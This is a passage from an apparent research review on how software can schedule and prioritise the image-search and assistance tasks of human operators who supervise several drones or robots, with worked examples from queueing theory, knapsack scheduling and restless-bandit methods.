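The way software presents its marks can reduce this problem. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people searching breast images relied too heavily on marks that appeared automatically. Presenting the marks differently led to fewer missed cancers without more false alarms. Software can also mark every place where a target could be, whether or not it detects one there. In *Errors in visual search* (2025), such marks reduced misses in simple laboratory displays, but people took longer to search. An operator with other vehicles waiting may not have the time.

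## In what order should the operator examine the images?

When an operator doesn't have time to search every image, software can work out which ones to search and in what order. In simulations by the MIT group, computed schedules scored about 5 percent higher than a simple rule of thumb in one setting and about 20 percent higher in another. It is much less certain that they would beat an operator's own choices, because no published study seems to have tested them with people searching images.

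### Filling a fixed amount of time

Bertuccelli and colleagues describe each search task by three numbers. The reward is the value of finding the target, the search time is how long the operator needs for the image, including any time spent switching between images, and the start time is when the image becomes available. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible before the mission ends. The operator cannot interrupt a search, and an aircraft that has reached its target circles there until the operator opens its image.

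If every image is available from the start, only the selection matters, because any order of the same searches takes equally long. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items that fit. With R for reward, t for search time and T for mission time, it reads:

maximise R₁x₁ + R₂x₂ + … + Rₙxₙ

while t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + tₙxₙ ≤ T

Each x is 1 if the operator searches that image and 0 if not. Bertuccelli and colleagues give an example with five tasks:

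| Task | Reward | Search time | Start time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 52 | 28 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 64 | 25 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 78 | 22 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 96 | 26 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 118 | 24 |

All five search tasks together take 408 time units. Suppose the mission lasts 245 units and, for now, that all the images are available at the beginning. Tasks 3 and 5, which have the two most valuable targets, take 196 units and are worth 14.3 together. That leaves 49 units, three too few for task 1. Tasks 2, 3 and 4 take 238 units and are worth 15.1, the highest total possible. This selection leaves out target 5, the most valuable, because it takes so long to find.

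Five tasks allow 32 selections, few enough to check by hand. Twenty tasks allow more than a million, so an operator in the middle of a mission would need a computer to find the best selection.

### When images arrive at different times

With different start times, the software has to choose an order as well as a selection. Bertuccelli and colleagues number the places in the schedule and let the software decide which task, if any, goes in each place. The schedule has to obey five rules:

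- Each task appears at most once.
- Each place holds at most one task.
- A search ends no earlier than the image's start time plus its search time, so the operator cannot begin before the aircraft arrives.
- A search ends no earlier than the end of the previous search plus its own search time, so the operator never searches two images at once.
- Every search in the schedule ends before the mission does.

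Factories schedule jobs on a single machine in a similar way, but they usually have to do every job and try to keep delays short. Here the software can skip a task.

The best schedule sometimes includes idle time. Suppose a mission lasts 65 time units. An image worth 2 points is available now and takes 60 units to search, while one worth 6 points arrives in 20 units and takes 40. An operator who starts at once earns 2 points and has too little time left for the better image, but one who waits for it earns 6.

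In the five-task example, the first image arrives at 22 units. Tasks 2, 3 and 4 would now end at 22 + 238 = 260, which is too late for a mission of 245 units. If the operator starts with task 3, that search ends at 22 + 78 = 100, and task 5 then ends at 100 + 118 = 218. Together, tasks 3 and 5 are worth 14.3 points, more than any other selection that finishes in time.

The paper's text wrongly gives 12.4, from tasks 1, 2 and 3, as the maximum for 245 units. Those tasks fit, ending at 216, but they are worth less than tasks 3 and 5. A later passage gives the correct answer, 14.3, for a mission of 250 units.

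This formulation assumes that a target stays in place while an aircraft circles for as long as necessary. If the target were a moving truck, the schedule would also need a latest time for each search. These time limits would be easy to add, but fewer selections would then fit.

### Allowing for wrong answers

In the schedule so far, every search succeeds. Bertuccelli and colleagues make it more realistic by multiplying each reward by the chance that the operator finds the target. They take this chance, which is lower for longer searches, from the accuracy curve fitted to the simulator data.

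| Task | Reward | Detection probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.11 | 0.8 |

Task 5 has the highest reward, but the operator would find the target only about one time in nine. With 245 units, tasks 3 and 5 together have an expected reward of about 3.3, less than a quarter of their nominal 14.3. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 together have a lower nominal reward, 12.4, but a higher expected reward, about 5.2, so they are the better choice.

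With 400 units of time, both methods select tasks 2, 3, 4 and 5, which end at 378. All five tasks would take until 430, so both methods leave out task 1, which is worth least by either measure. The nominal reward is 22.5 and the expected reward is about 6.5, so a planner who ignored accuracy would choose the right tasks but overestimate their reward by a factor of more than three.

Working through other mission lengths by the same rules shows when accuracy affects the choice:

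| Mission time | Best tasks, ignoring accuracy | Their expected reward | Best tasks, allowing for accuracy | Their expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 0.8 | 1, 2 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 2, 3 | 4.9 | 2, 3 | 4.9 |
| 245 | 3, 5 | 3.3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5.2 |
| 300 | 2, 3, 5 | 5.8 | 2, 3, 5 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6.5 |

If the software ignores accuracy, a longer mission can produce a worse result. In 200 time units, the operator doesn't have time for both task 5 and another valuable target, and so searches tasks 2 and 3. With 245 units, the software replaces task 2 with task 5, and the expected reward drops by a third.

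Bertuccelli and colleagues also compared the two methods on 100 random sets of seven and nine tasks, and the schedules that allowed for accuracy had higher expected rewards. This result was almost inevitable, because the researchers scored both methods with the same accuracy curve that the method allowing for accuracy used to choose its tasks. The comparison can show how much a planner would lose by ignoring a correct curve, but not whether this curve is correct.

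The five-task example also exaggerates how much accuracy matters in an ordinary mission. Its shortest search takes 52 units, whereas half the searches in the simulator took less than about 22 seconds. For searches of 15 to 40 seconds, the curve gives detection probabilities between 0.85 and 0.69. Weighting by accuracy then changes the relative value of two targets by less than a fifth, which often won't change the choice between them. The weighting matters most for the hardest images, where the curve is least certain.

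### How much better than a greedy operator?

Whether such a schedule is useful depends on what the operator would do without it. Bertuccelli and colleagues assumed a greedy operator, who keeps picking the most rewarding task that fits in the remaining time. They based this on earlier studies suggesting that people plan only a few steps ahead.

With the five tasks and 245 units of time, a greedy operator takes task 5, then task 3, and has no time for anything else. This is also the best selection if accuracy is ignored, so planning ahead gains nothing. With 200 units, the greedy operator again starts with task 5, which leaves time only for task 1. Tasks 5 and 1 have an expected reward of 1.1, compared with 4.9 for tasks 2 and 3.

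The researchers then generated 200 random sets of tasks and tried mission times from 100 to 300 units. When searches were long and few fitted into the mission, the computed schedule earned about 5 percent more than the greedy operator at moderate mission lengths. It earned about 20 percent more when searches were shorter and there was more room to combine them.

These gains come from simulations, and the computed schedule had an advantage because it maximised the score the researchers used for the comparison. The greedy operator also appears to have chosen images by nominal reward, while the software took accuracy into account. If so, some of the gain came from knowing which images were hard rather than from planning ahead.

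In the five-task example, knowing which images are hard provides nearly all the benefit of a full schedule. An operator who always picks the task with the highest expected reward gets the best possible result with 200, 245, 300 or 400 units, and falls about 9 percent short with 150. A list sorted by expected reward might therefore give an operator most of that benefit, and it would be easier to understand than a full schedule. Larger sets of tasks could leave more room for planning, so someone would have to test this before relying on it.

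Real operators may also do better or worse than the greedy one. They can see that an image looks easy, whereas the software has to be given an estimate. But unlike the greedy operator, they can forget about a waiting aircraft, as participants in MAUVE often did.

### When the estimates are wrong

A schedule depends on estimates of accuracy, search time and reward. Errors in the accuracy curve affect the expected reward more than they affect the choice of tasks, at least in the five-task example. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 remain the best choice for 245 units at every slope the researchers consider plausible, but their expected reward falls from 7.7 with the flattest curve to 2.8 with the steepest.

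Bertuccelli and colleagues found larger effects with nine tasks. In the shortest of three missions, changing the curve did not change the best schedule. In the longest, the best schedule was tasks 5, 4 and 3 with the fitted curve, but tasks 2, 1, 4 and 3 with a curve shifted in one direction. A planner would therefore need a more accurate curve for a long mission than for a short one.

If the schedule assumes the wrong search times, the operator may be unable to finish it. The researchers planned a five-task mission using average search times, then ran it 100 times with random ones. In one scenario, the reward was almost 10 percent lower than planned. For some mission lengths, it fell short of the plan in up to 40 percent of runs.

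Putting the least valuable search last limits the loss if a search takes longer than expected. With 245 units of time, the operator can finish tasks 1, 2 and 3 in any order if the estimates are right, so all orders are equally good in the basic formulation. But if task 3 takes 40 units longer than expected, an operator who searches in the order 3, 2, 1 runs out of time for task 1 and loses an expected reward of 0.2, while one who searches in the order 1, 2, 3 runs out of time for task 3 and loses 2.5.

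If all the tasks take equally long, the operator should do the most valuable one first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that share one person's attention, applies this rule to questions waiting for an answer and traces it to a scheduling result that Smith published in 1956.

Rewards are the hardest of the three to check, because no experiment can measure what a target is worth to a commander. The formulation assumes that someone has set a value for each target before the operator sees the image. The effect of an error in that value depends on the planning method. For 245 units, a planner who ignores accuracy drops task 5 if its reward falls from 7.4 to below 5.5, while a planner who allows for accuracy adds it only if the reward rises to about 24.

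The formulation also has no penalty for wrong answers, since marking an empty roof earns zero, the same as not searching. And it assumes that every image contains a target. If there were an even chance of a target in image 3, its expected reward would be 1.2 instead of 2.5. A planner could include that chance in the calculation, but would first have to estimate it.

Weighting by accuracy also tends to leave the hardest images until last or drop them. A commander might not want this, because an enemy may take the most trouble to hide its most valuable equipment. The commander can correct for this by giving such targets a higher reward, but has to know in advance where they might be.

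### Leaving room for slow searches

A planner can guard against slow searches by making the schedule a little less full. Bertuccelli and Cummings (2011), in *Scenario-based robust scheduling for collaborative human-UAV visual search tasks*, developed a way to decide how much room to leave. Their software draws many possible sets of search times from the lognormal distribution fitted to earlier participants. It then works out when each schedule would end with each set of times, and maximises:

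total reward − β × worst overrun

The worst overrun is the furthest that the schedule runs past the end of the mission with any of the sampled sets, or zero if it always ends on time. The designer chooses β, the number of points to deduct for each unit of overrun, and can set it to zero to make the software ignore overruns.

Suppose the software draws only three sets of times for the five-task mission of 245 units. Tasks 3 and 5 end at 190, 225 and 300, so they overrun by at most 55. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 end at 200, 230 and 260, so they overrun by at most 15. If β is 0.04, tasks 3 and 5 score 14.3 − 2.2 = 12.1 and tasks 1, 2 and 3 score 12.4 − 0.6 = 11.8, so the software picks tasks 3 and 5. If β is 0.1, the scores are 8.8 and 10.9, so it picks tasks 1, 2 and 3. The total time for two long searches tends to vary more than the total for three shorter ones, because with three, a quick search is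 more likely to make up for a slow one.

In one of their simulations, each target was worth between 5 and 10 points, and they ran each schedule 1,000 times:

| Schedule | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Based on average search times | 16.99 | 2.25 |
| Robust | 14.99 | 0.12 |

The ordinary schedule overran in 16.8 percent of runs, while the robust one very rarely did. On average, the robust schedule ended about 15 time units before the deadline, compared with 5 for the ordinary one.

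The robust schedule's mean reward is 12 percent lower than the ordinary schedule's, but its result is nearly certain. If the ordinary schedule finished on time in five missions out of six, earning 18 points, and overran and lost a target in the other, earning 12, its mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly those in the table. It would then beat the robust schedule by three points in five missions out of six and lose by three points in the other.

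Based on those figures, the ordinary schedule is the better choice for a commander who wants to find as many targets as possible over many missions. The robust schedule makes sense if a shortfall would be especially harmful, for example because another unit has planned its operation around the results. Bertuccelli and Cummings also argue that operators may lose trust in software whose schedules they often cannot finish. This is plausible, but their simulations did not involve human operators and so could not test it.

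Caution can also raise the mean reward. When all images were available from the start, a moderate penalty roughly doubled the mean in short missions and raised it by about 7 percent in some longer ones. A short mission has room for only a few searches, so one slow search can lose the operator a large part of the total reward. But too high a penalty lowered the mean below that of the ordinary schedule. In another example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cut the standard deviation from 2.70 to 0.79 but also lowered the mean from 5.44 to 3.84.

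Designers must also choose how many sets of search times to draw. The software plans for the worst of them, and the worst of 200 is usually worse than the worst of 20, so drawing more sets makes the schedules more cautious. It also makes them take longer to compute. Bertuccelli and Cummings describe choosing the right number as an open problem.

The robust version handles uncertain search times but again counts every finished search as a success. It could therefore select a target like number 5, which the operator would probably not find. A designer could use expected rewards in the robust version too, but it would then also depend on the accuracy curve.

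A simpler remedy for slow searches is to compute a new schedule after each one. The software can then plan for the time left and drop the least valuable task if necessary. This would probably remove part of the robust schedule's advantage, since a slow search early in the mission would no longer disrupt the whole plan. Bertuccelli and Cummings left open whether robust planning still helps when the software replans during the mission. When new images keep appearing, the software has to replan anyway.

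### The missing experiment

Bertuccelli and colleagues reported in 2010 that an experiment with people was under way. Participants would search images in a simulator called HOSS (Helping Operators Schedule Search tasks), which listed each task's reward, start time and expected search time. They would make their own schedules, receive a computed schedule that they could change, or receive one that they had to follow. Some would also see a preview of each image, to test whether this helps people judge how hard the search will be. The software would use the simpler method, which ignores accuracy, and the researchers left the accuracy-weighted version for later.

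According to the paper's conclusion, analysis of the results was already under way. In 2011, the abstract of the robust scheduling paper still said that results from human participants would be included "for the final draft", but the published paper contains only simulations.

dblp's *Luca F. Bertuccelli*, an index of Bertuccelli's publications as it stood in April 2024, lists no paper that appears to report the experiment. The index leaves out some conference papers, including the one that announced it, so the results may have appeared somewhere less visible. It does list two papers on robust scheduling that Bertuccelli wrote with Jeffrey Peters in 2016.

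Peters's dissertation, *Coordination Strategies for Human Supervisory Control of Robotic Teams* (2017), continues the work and again tests the robust schedules in numerical studies. A later chapter plans the aircraft's routes and the operator's schedule together. This removes a limitation of the original formulation, which treats start times as fixed although the routes largely determine them. The combined plan is meant to keep the operator's workload within a range where people perform well and to keep the aircraft from circling unnecessarily.

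More recent research still often assumes that task times are known. For example, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes a 2022 method by Cai and colleagues that uses known task times to schedule human help for robots. A 2024 method by Costen and colleagues instead learns how well operators perform while deciding which robot gets help. This approach could eventually replace the use of a single accuracy curve for all operators.

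### The closest test with people

The closest study to the missing experiment is the maze study in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), in which software told people which of eight simulated robots to help next. The same 12 people worked in three conditions, in which they chose robots themselves, saw the software's recommendations highlighted, or had the software choose.

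Robots needed help repeatedly, so the software ranked the situations a robot could be in, such as waiting for a destination or needing help with an object, rather than using a fixed list. Each of the eight minutes had a separate ranking. With 24 possible rankings a minute, there were about 110 billion combinations. The researchers searched for a good combination with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. Earlier participants had often made the mistake of sending robots into the maze during the last three minutes, and the resulting rankings gave this low priority.

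The model predicted that following this order would raise the score by nearly three points. In the experiment, scores did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and they were slightly lower when the software chose. Participants who chose for themselves did about as well even though they picked the kind of robot the software would have recommended only about half the time. Random choices would have matched about 30 percent of the time.

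One explanation is that the order matters less than the model predicted. Another, which fits the results well, is that the software's order was better, but people needed an extra 1.6 seconds for each robot they had not chosen, and this cancelled out the gain. With only 12 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

The maze task differs from an image search mission, but the result gives reason to doubt that a simulated gain of 5 or 20 percent would carry over to real operators. None of the scheduling simulations includes the time an operator needs to understand an image the software has chosen.

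The experiment also showed how easily search times can change. The researchers had upgraded their computer since the earlier study, and the new, more sensitive mouse wheel cut the average search from 20 seconds to 15. That was enough to make the model's original predictions wrong.

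## How should attention be divided when images keep arriving?

If the list of images is fixed, software can plan the whole mission at the start. In most missions, though, images keep arriving, so every extra second spent on one image also delays the review of images the aircraft have not yet sent. The operator has to decide which images to open and how long to look at each, and may do better to skip some.

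### Load and backlog

The arrival rate is the average number of images that arrive per minute. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average search time gives the load, the share of the operator's time that the arriving work would fill. Suppose a new target appears every 30 seconds on average, as in Bertuccelli and Cummings's experiment, and a search takes 21.8 seconds on average. Searching alone then creates a load of 21.8 ÷ 30, or about 73 percent. Utilization can be lower than the load because it counts only the work the operator does.

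At any load below 100 percent, the operator can keep up on average, but a backlog shrinks only in spare time. After a search that takes 60 seconds instead of 21.8, the operator is 38 seconds behind. At a load of 73 percent, 27 seconds of every 100 are spare, so catching up takes about 2.3 minutes. At 95 percent, it takes almost 13 minutes, and another slow search will probably come before the operator has caught up.

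If images arrive at random, and the standard deviation of the search times equals their mean, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

average wait = average search time × load ÷ (1 − load)

| New image every | Load | Average wait | Images waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.6 s | 50% | 22 s | 0.5 |
| 30.0 s | 73% | 58 s | 1.9 |
| 24.2 s | 90% | 3.3 min | 8 |
| 22.9 s | 95% | 6.9 min | 18 |
| 22.0 s | 99% | 36 min | 98 |

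Between 90 and 95 percent, the images arrive only 1.3 seconds closer together, but the average wait doubles.

Search times in the simulator varied somewhat less than the formula assumes, which would shorten the waits by 9 to 28 percent, depending on how one reads the published variance. The table also gives long-run averages, but a 20-minute mission would end before the longest waits built up. With six aircraft, at most six images can wait at the screen, so most of a long backlog would be targets that no aircraft had reached.

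### Why an even split can fail

An operator who is falling behind can spend less time on each image. How much this harms decisions depends on how accuracy changes with viewing time. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, used an S-shaped curve, in which the chance of a correct decision stays low for the first few seconds, then climbs steeply and levels off. It describes similar images that the operator views for a set time, whereas the accuracy curve from the simulator data fell with search time because hard images took longer.

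The drift-diffusion model can produce such a curve. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, describe an operator who must answer at a deadline and reports a target only if the evidence is by then above a threshold k. If there is a target, the chance of reporting it after t seconds is:

Φ((At − k) ÷ (c√t))

A and c are again the drift and the noise strength, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. With a drift of 0.2, noise of 1 and a threshold of 3, the chance that the operator reports a target is 3 percent after 2 seconds, 34 percent after 9 and 66 percent after 25. With a threshold of zero, the operator starts out guessing, and the chances at those times are 61, 73 and 84 percent, with the fastest rise at the beginning. The slow start at the higher threshold therefore comes from operators wanting some evidence before they report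 a target.

When accuracy rises slowly at first, an operator can make more correct decisions by concentrating on one image than by dividing the time equally. Suppose the chance of a correct decision after t seconds is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(t − 20)/4)), and the operator has 30 seconds for two images. With 15 seconds each, the chance is about 0.22 per image, or 0.45 correct decisions on average. If one image gets all 30 seconds, the chance is 0.92 for that image and about 0.01 for the other, or 0.93 correct decisions on average.

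On this curve, each second spent viewing an image adds more benefit than the one before, up to 20 seconds. An operator who has two images and less than 40 seconds in total should therefore skip one and spend all the time on the other. With more than 40 seconds, the operator should divide the time equally between them.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version for any number of identical images. The operator should pick some number of images, m, give each an equal share of the total time T, and skip the rest. The best m is the one that maximises m × f(T/m), where f is the accuracy curve. In their example, the operator has 30 seconds for ten images, and accuracy reaches 50 percent after 5 seconds:

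| Images viewed | Time for each | Chance of a correct decision | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 s | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 5 s | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 6 s | 0.73 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 7.5 s | 0.92 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 10 s | 0.99 | 2.98 |

The best policy is to view four of the ten images and skip the other six. An operator who treats all ten equally makes only a third as many correct decisions. Viewing five is almost as good as viewing four, so the operator needs only a rough idea of how many to view.

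If accuracy rises fastest at the beginning, the same mathematics leads to the opposite policy of viewing every image for an equal time. A designer therefore has to know how accurate operators become in the first few seconds before telling them to skip any images. Like the fixed-list schedules, the calculation includes no penalty for wrong answers.

### Looking a few images ahead

Images can also lose value while they wait, for example if the target drives away. Suppose the operator again has ten images and the same curve, with no overall time limit. A correct decision earns one point, but each waiting image loses 0.02 points per second. With ten images waiting, the total loss is 0.2 points per second, which is more than a look of any length can earn per second.

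According to the formula that Srivastava and colleagues derive, the operator should skip the first four images, view the fifth for 6.8 seconds, and then spend gradually longer on later images, up to 8.9 seconds on the last. As the backlog grows, the recommended time shrinks to a minimum and then drops straight to zero, so the formula never recommends a two-second glance.

When new images keep arriving, nobody can calculate all the viewing times in advance. Srivastava and colleagues instead have the software plan a short way ahead and revise the plan after each image:

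1. The software counts the images that are waiting.
2. It plans viewing times for the next ten images, assuming that new ones arrive at the average rate. Some of these times may be zero. The plan maximises expected accuracy minus the value lost through waiting.
3. It tells the operator how long to spend on the first image, or to skip it.
4. When the operator has finished, the software counts again and makes a new plan.

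If n images are waiting and each loses c points per second, they lose cnt points in total during a look of t seconds. New images also arrive during the look at a rate λ and wait for half of it on average, which adds cλt²/2 to the loss.

In the simulations, planning for one image at a time did almost as well as looking ahead when images arrived slowly enough that about one was waiting. Looking ahead should therefore matter mainly when there is a backlog.

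Srivastava, Surana and Bullo, in *Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, gave each image its own value and accuracy curve, let the software recommend rests, and included images the operator must not skip. In their example, the benefit per image stayed nearly constant up to a critical arrival rate and then fell, while the benefit per unit of time rose until that rate and then levelled off. Beyond that rate, extra aircraft would bring in more images without helping the operator achieve more.

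The papers recommend designing the system for the critical rate, at which a new image is expected just as the operator finishes the last one. This is risky because it puts the operator's workload at about 100 percent of capacity. The calculation uses average arrivals, and if images arrived at random, a queue would build up quickly unless the operator skipped some. The papers test these policies with numerical examples, so they do not show whether people can follow an instruction to look at an image for exactly 7.5 seconds, or whether people search as well when they try to.

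### Holding images back

If an operator slows down after a long busy spell, a short pause might get more done than continuous work. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, developed a policy that holds tasks back without dropping any. They describe recent busyness by a number x between 0 and 1, which changes over time as:

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

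Here b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 otherwise, and τ sets how quickly past activity stops affecting x. If τ is five minutes, a one-minute pause lowers x from 0.90 to 0.74. Task time is a U-shaped function of x, like the delays in Nehme's simulation.

The policy releases the next task only when x is below a threshold. Savla and Frazzoli prove that, with the right threshold, this keeps the queue from growing without limit at the highest arrival rate any policy can handle.

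Resting for a fifth of the time lets an operator complete more searches only if working continuously would make each search more than 25 percent longer. For example, an operator who needs 20 seconds per search at 80 percent utilization completes 2.4 searches a minute. If each search took 26 seconds without breaks, the same operator would complete 2.3 a minute. If each took only 23 seconds, working continuously would be better.

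The evidence that image searches slow down this much is weak. Savla and Frazzoli call the experimental justification from their earlier work "loose", and Nehme's participants searched faster with the busier team.

Savla and Frazzoli's follow-up, *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, let the tasks vary in size and found that the operator could sustain a higher arrival rate than with equal tasks. They measured only whether the queue stays bounded, so the result does not mean that waits are shorter. If images arrive faster than the operator can ever search them, holding them back only lengthens the queue, and someone has to drop some of them.

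A recent hospital simulation applies a similar rule to delivery robots, which need staff to load them, receive the goods and sometimes clean them. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) replayed days from 33,079 recorded transport requests with two simulated robots. Software that forecast the staff time each trip would need and tried to minimise lateness still started 46 percent of its trips when no transporter was idle, compared with 18 percent when the same number of trips started at random.

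Calls for help fell by half when robots were sent only if idle staff could help them. This policy also reduced lateness by 0.086 minutes per request, counting each urgent request four times. Most of this small gain came from sending fewer robots, and average lateness was lowest when people carried everything.

Siwek and Świetlicka could separate these effects because they compared each rule with choosing the same number of trips at random. Policies that skip images need the same comparison. If software skips six images out of ten and the operator does better, skipping six at random might have helped just as much. If the images were identical, it would have, because all the gain would come from the number skipped.

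### Telling searchers when to move on

In *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested viewing-time advice on human participants, who looked for a person in short simulated aerial clips and judged whether the person had a weapon. Half the clips contained a person. An eye tracker followed each participant's gaze, and an on-screen sign read "Explore" or "Move On".

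The software changed the sign when three measures all suggested that more searching would hardly improve accuracy. These were the viewing time, the number of eye movements, and an estimate of how visible a target would have been from the places where the participant had looked. The researchers had calibrated all three in earlier sessions with other people. They also gave the software each clip's correct zoom and clutter level, which it would have to estimate in a real mission.

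Eighteen people each searched for 20 minutes with the aid and 20 minutes without it, and half started with the aid. They were told to complete as many clips as possible without losing accuracy.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Search time per clip | 2.88 s | 1.94 s |
| Clips completed | 54.3 | 57.9 |
| People found | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Weapons found | 89.4% | 92.4% |

Deza and colleagues describe the result as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, which is the ratio of the two search times, but the number of clips completed rose by only 7 percent. At 54 clips in 20 minutes, each clip took about 22 seconds, and searching took less than three. Participants spent the rest on steps such as fixing their gaze on a cross before each clip and rating their confidence afterwards. Saving one second per clip therefore could not have raised the number of clips by much.

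The size of the saving is uncertain, because the averages differ by 0.94 seconds but the paper's statistical test gives a difference of 0.31 seconds. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

A few participants said they felt pressure to finish before the sign changed, so some of the gain may have come from being hurried rather than from good advice. A sign that changed at random times would have shown how much. The searches were also about a tenth as long as those in the multi-vehicle simulator, so the saving may not carry over.

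Unlike the policies of Srivastava and colleagues, the aid ignores the queue. It recommends moving on when more time would add little accuracy, even if nothing else is waiting. It never recommends skipping a clip, so the experiment does not test whether skipping helps. The experiment also does not settle whether the accuracy curve is S-shaped. Deza and colleagues fitted curves for people's ability to tell targets from empty scenes, and these curves rise fastest at the start, but a cautious person's hit rate can still rise slowly at first on such a curve.

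### Choosing which robot to help next

An operator may also have to choose between robots whose situations change while they wait. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, treat this as a restless bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler can play only a few machines at a time, and "restless" means that the others keep changing meanwhile. Here the machines are robots, and playing one means helping it.

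The method gives each robot an index, which is the largest penalty per unit of time at which helping it would still be worthwhile. The operator helps the robot with the highest index, if that index is above zero. If there are three operators, they help the top three.

In the simplest case, a stuck robot needs no more help once it is free. Its index is then the number of points it loses per time step multiplied by the chance that help frees it in that step. A robot that loses 4 points per step and has a 50 percent chance scores 2. One that loses 6 points per step and has a 25 percent chance scores 1.5, so it waits even though it loses points faster.

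Dahiya and colleagues also cover robots that are still working but would do better with help. In their simulation, robots travel through a city and may get stuck on the way. The method assumes that:

- the robots do not affect one another;
- the software knows each robot's situation and its chances of progress or failure, with and without help;
- all operators are equally good, and each helps one robot at a time;
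- a stuck robot stays stuck until someone helps it.

The index also has to be well defined, which requires that raising the price of help never makes help worthwhile where it was not before. This held in 940 to 999 of 1,000 random test cases, depending on how heavily the calculation discounted later costs.

The index method's main advantage is speed. Each robot in the simulation could be in 15 situations, so four robots had about 50,000 combinations and ten would have more than 500 billion. An exact solution has to account for these combinations, whereas the index method treats each robot separately. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of robots and does not depend on the number of operators. With nine robots and three operators, each decision took about two millionths of a second once the indices had been calculated, compared with about a minute for a method that looked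 two steps ahead.

With up to four robots and two operators, the index method's results stayed within 13 percent of the best possible. The gap widened as the number of robots per operator rose, which is a drawback if one person is to supervise many vehicles. In larger simulations, the method beat simpler rules, including one that helped stuck robots at random. The operators were simulated and switched between robots instantly. People in the maze study were slower with robots that software had chosen for them, so a method that switches often could lose part of its advantage with real operators.

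*When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on what else is waiting. Its alternative method calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person, and chooses based on those delays. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07 percent of the optimum on average.

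If the software knows exactly how long each task takes, it can plan all of the operator's help in advance, but the calculation quickly gets slower as robots and tasks are added. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) needed about 8 seconds to find the best plan for two robots with eight tasks each, and almost five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. They developed a faster approximate method for larger teams.

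Communication can also limit help. In *FlyKites* (2025), a system for robots that explore with poor communications, each request for help has a priority and a minimum duration. Throughout that time, the robot must stay in place while a chain of other robots relays its signal to the operator. Helping one robot can therefore occupy several others, which breaks the assumption that robots do not affect one another.

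When several people share the robots, the software can also choose who helps. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) describes software that rates each person's abilities from past results and weighs them against the urgency of the problem and how much work each person has already done. In a simulation with one operator beside the robot and one working remotely, the pair solved 95 percent of problems in time, compared with 78 percent with random assignment.

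Random assignment is easy to beat, though. The operator beside the robot solved every problem in time under both methods, so sending everything to that person would apparently have succeeded 100 percent of the time. Compared with that, the new method spares the operator some work but succeeds slightly less often.

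## Does it help to put off a difficult image and look again?

An operator who gets stuck on an image can requeue it, which means abandoning the search task and putting it back among the waiting tasks. Any later look at that image is called a relook. In the main experiment on requeuing, having the option made participants' answers more accurate, but they found no more targets overall. Their answers on a second look were wrong about twice as often as those on a first look.

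### A pool of postponed images

Bertuccelli and Cummings based their model on retrial queues, in which a customer who finds the server busy leaves and tries again later. The customers who have left form a pool known as the orbit. In the search version, the operator fills the pool by giving up on images:

1. A target appears at a random time, and an aircraft flies to it and circles.
2. The operator opens the images in the order in which the aircraft arrive. The computer draws a search time at random from the distribution fitted to earlier participants.
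3. If the search time is below a limit, the operator answers, and the accuracy curve from the simulator data gives the chance that the answer is right.
4. If the search time is above the limit, the operator stops at the limit and the image joins the pool. An aircraft may return to it later, or the operator may never see it again.

Bertuccelli and colleagues chose a limit of 25 seconds because the accuracy curve drops below 80 percent there. They ran simulations because the standard formulas for retrial queues assume that the server returns to postponed tasks only when no new ones are waiting, whereas a real operator can reopen an old image at any time.

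The simulations predicted that accuracy would rise while the share of targets found would fall. With a new target every 40 seconds and no requeueing, operators found 62 percent of all targets. When they requeued 30 percent of their searches, they still found 60 percent, but when they requeued 80 percent, they found only 42 percent. Over the same range, their accuracy rose from about 82 to 86 percent. The trade-off follows from a simple relation:

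share of targets found = (answers per minute × detection probability) ÷ new targets per minute

A rise in accuracy from 82 to 86 percent helps the operator find more targets only if the number of answers falls by less than 5 percent. It can easily fall by more than that if the operator often stops without answering.

The predicted rise in accuracy follows from the assumptions. The curve gives lower accuracy for longer searches, so cutting off long searches has to raise the average. The simulation also appears to draw a new search time whenever an aircraft returns to a target. If so, an image that took too long the first time is as likely as any other to be quick the next time. The model also doesn't make second looks less accurate than first ones.

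### Requeueing with real people

Bertuccelli and Cummings then tested requeueing in their RESCHU experiment with 36 people and six aircraft each. After ten minutes of training, each participant did three 20-minute sessions, one in each of these modes:

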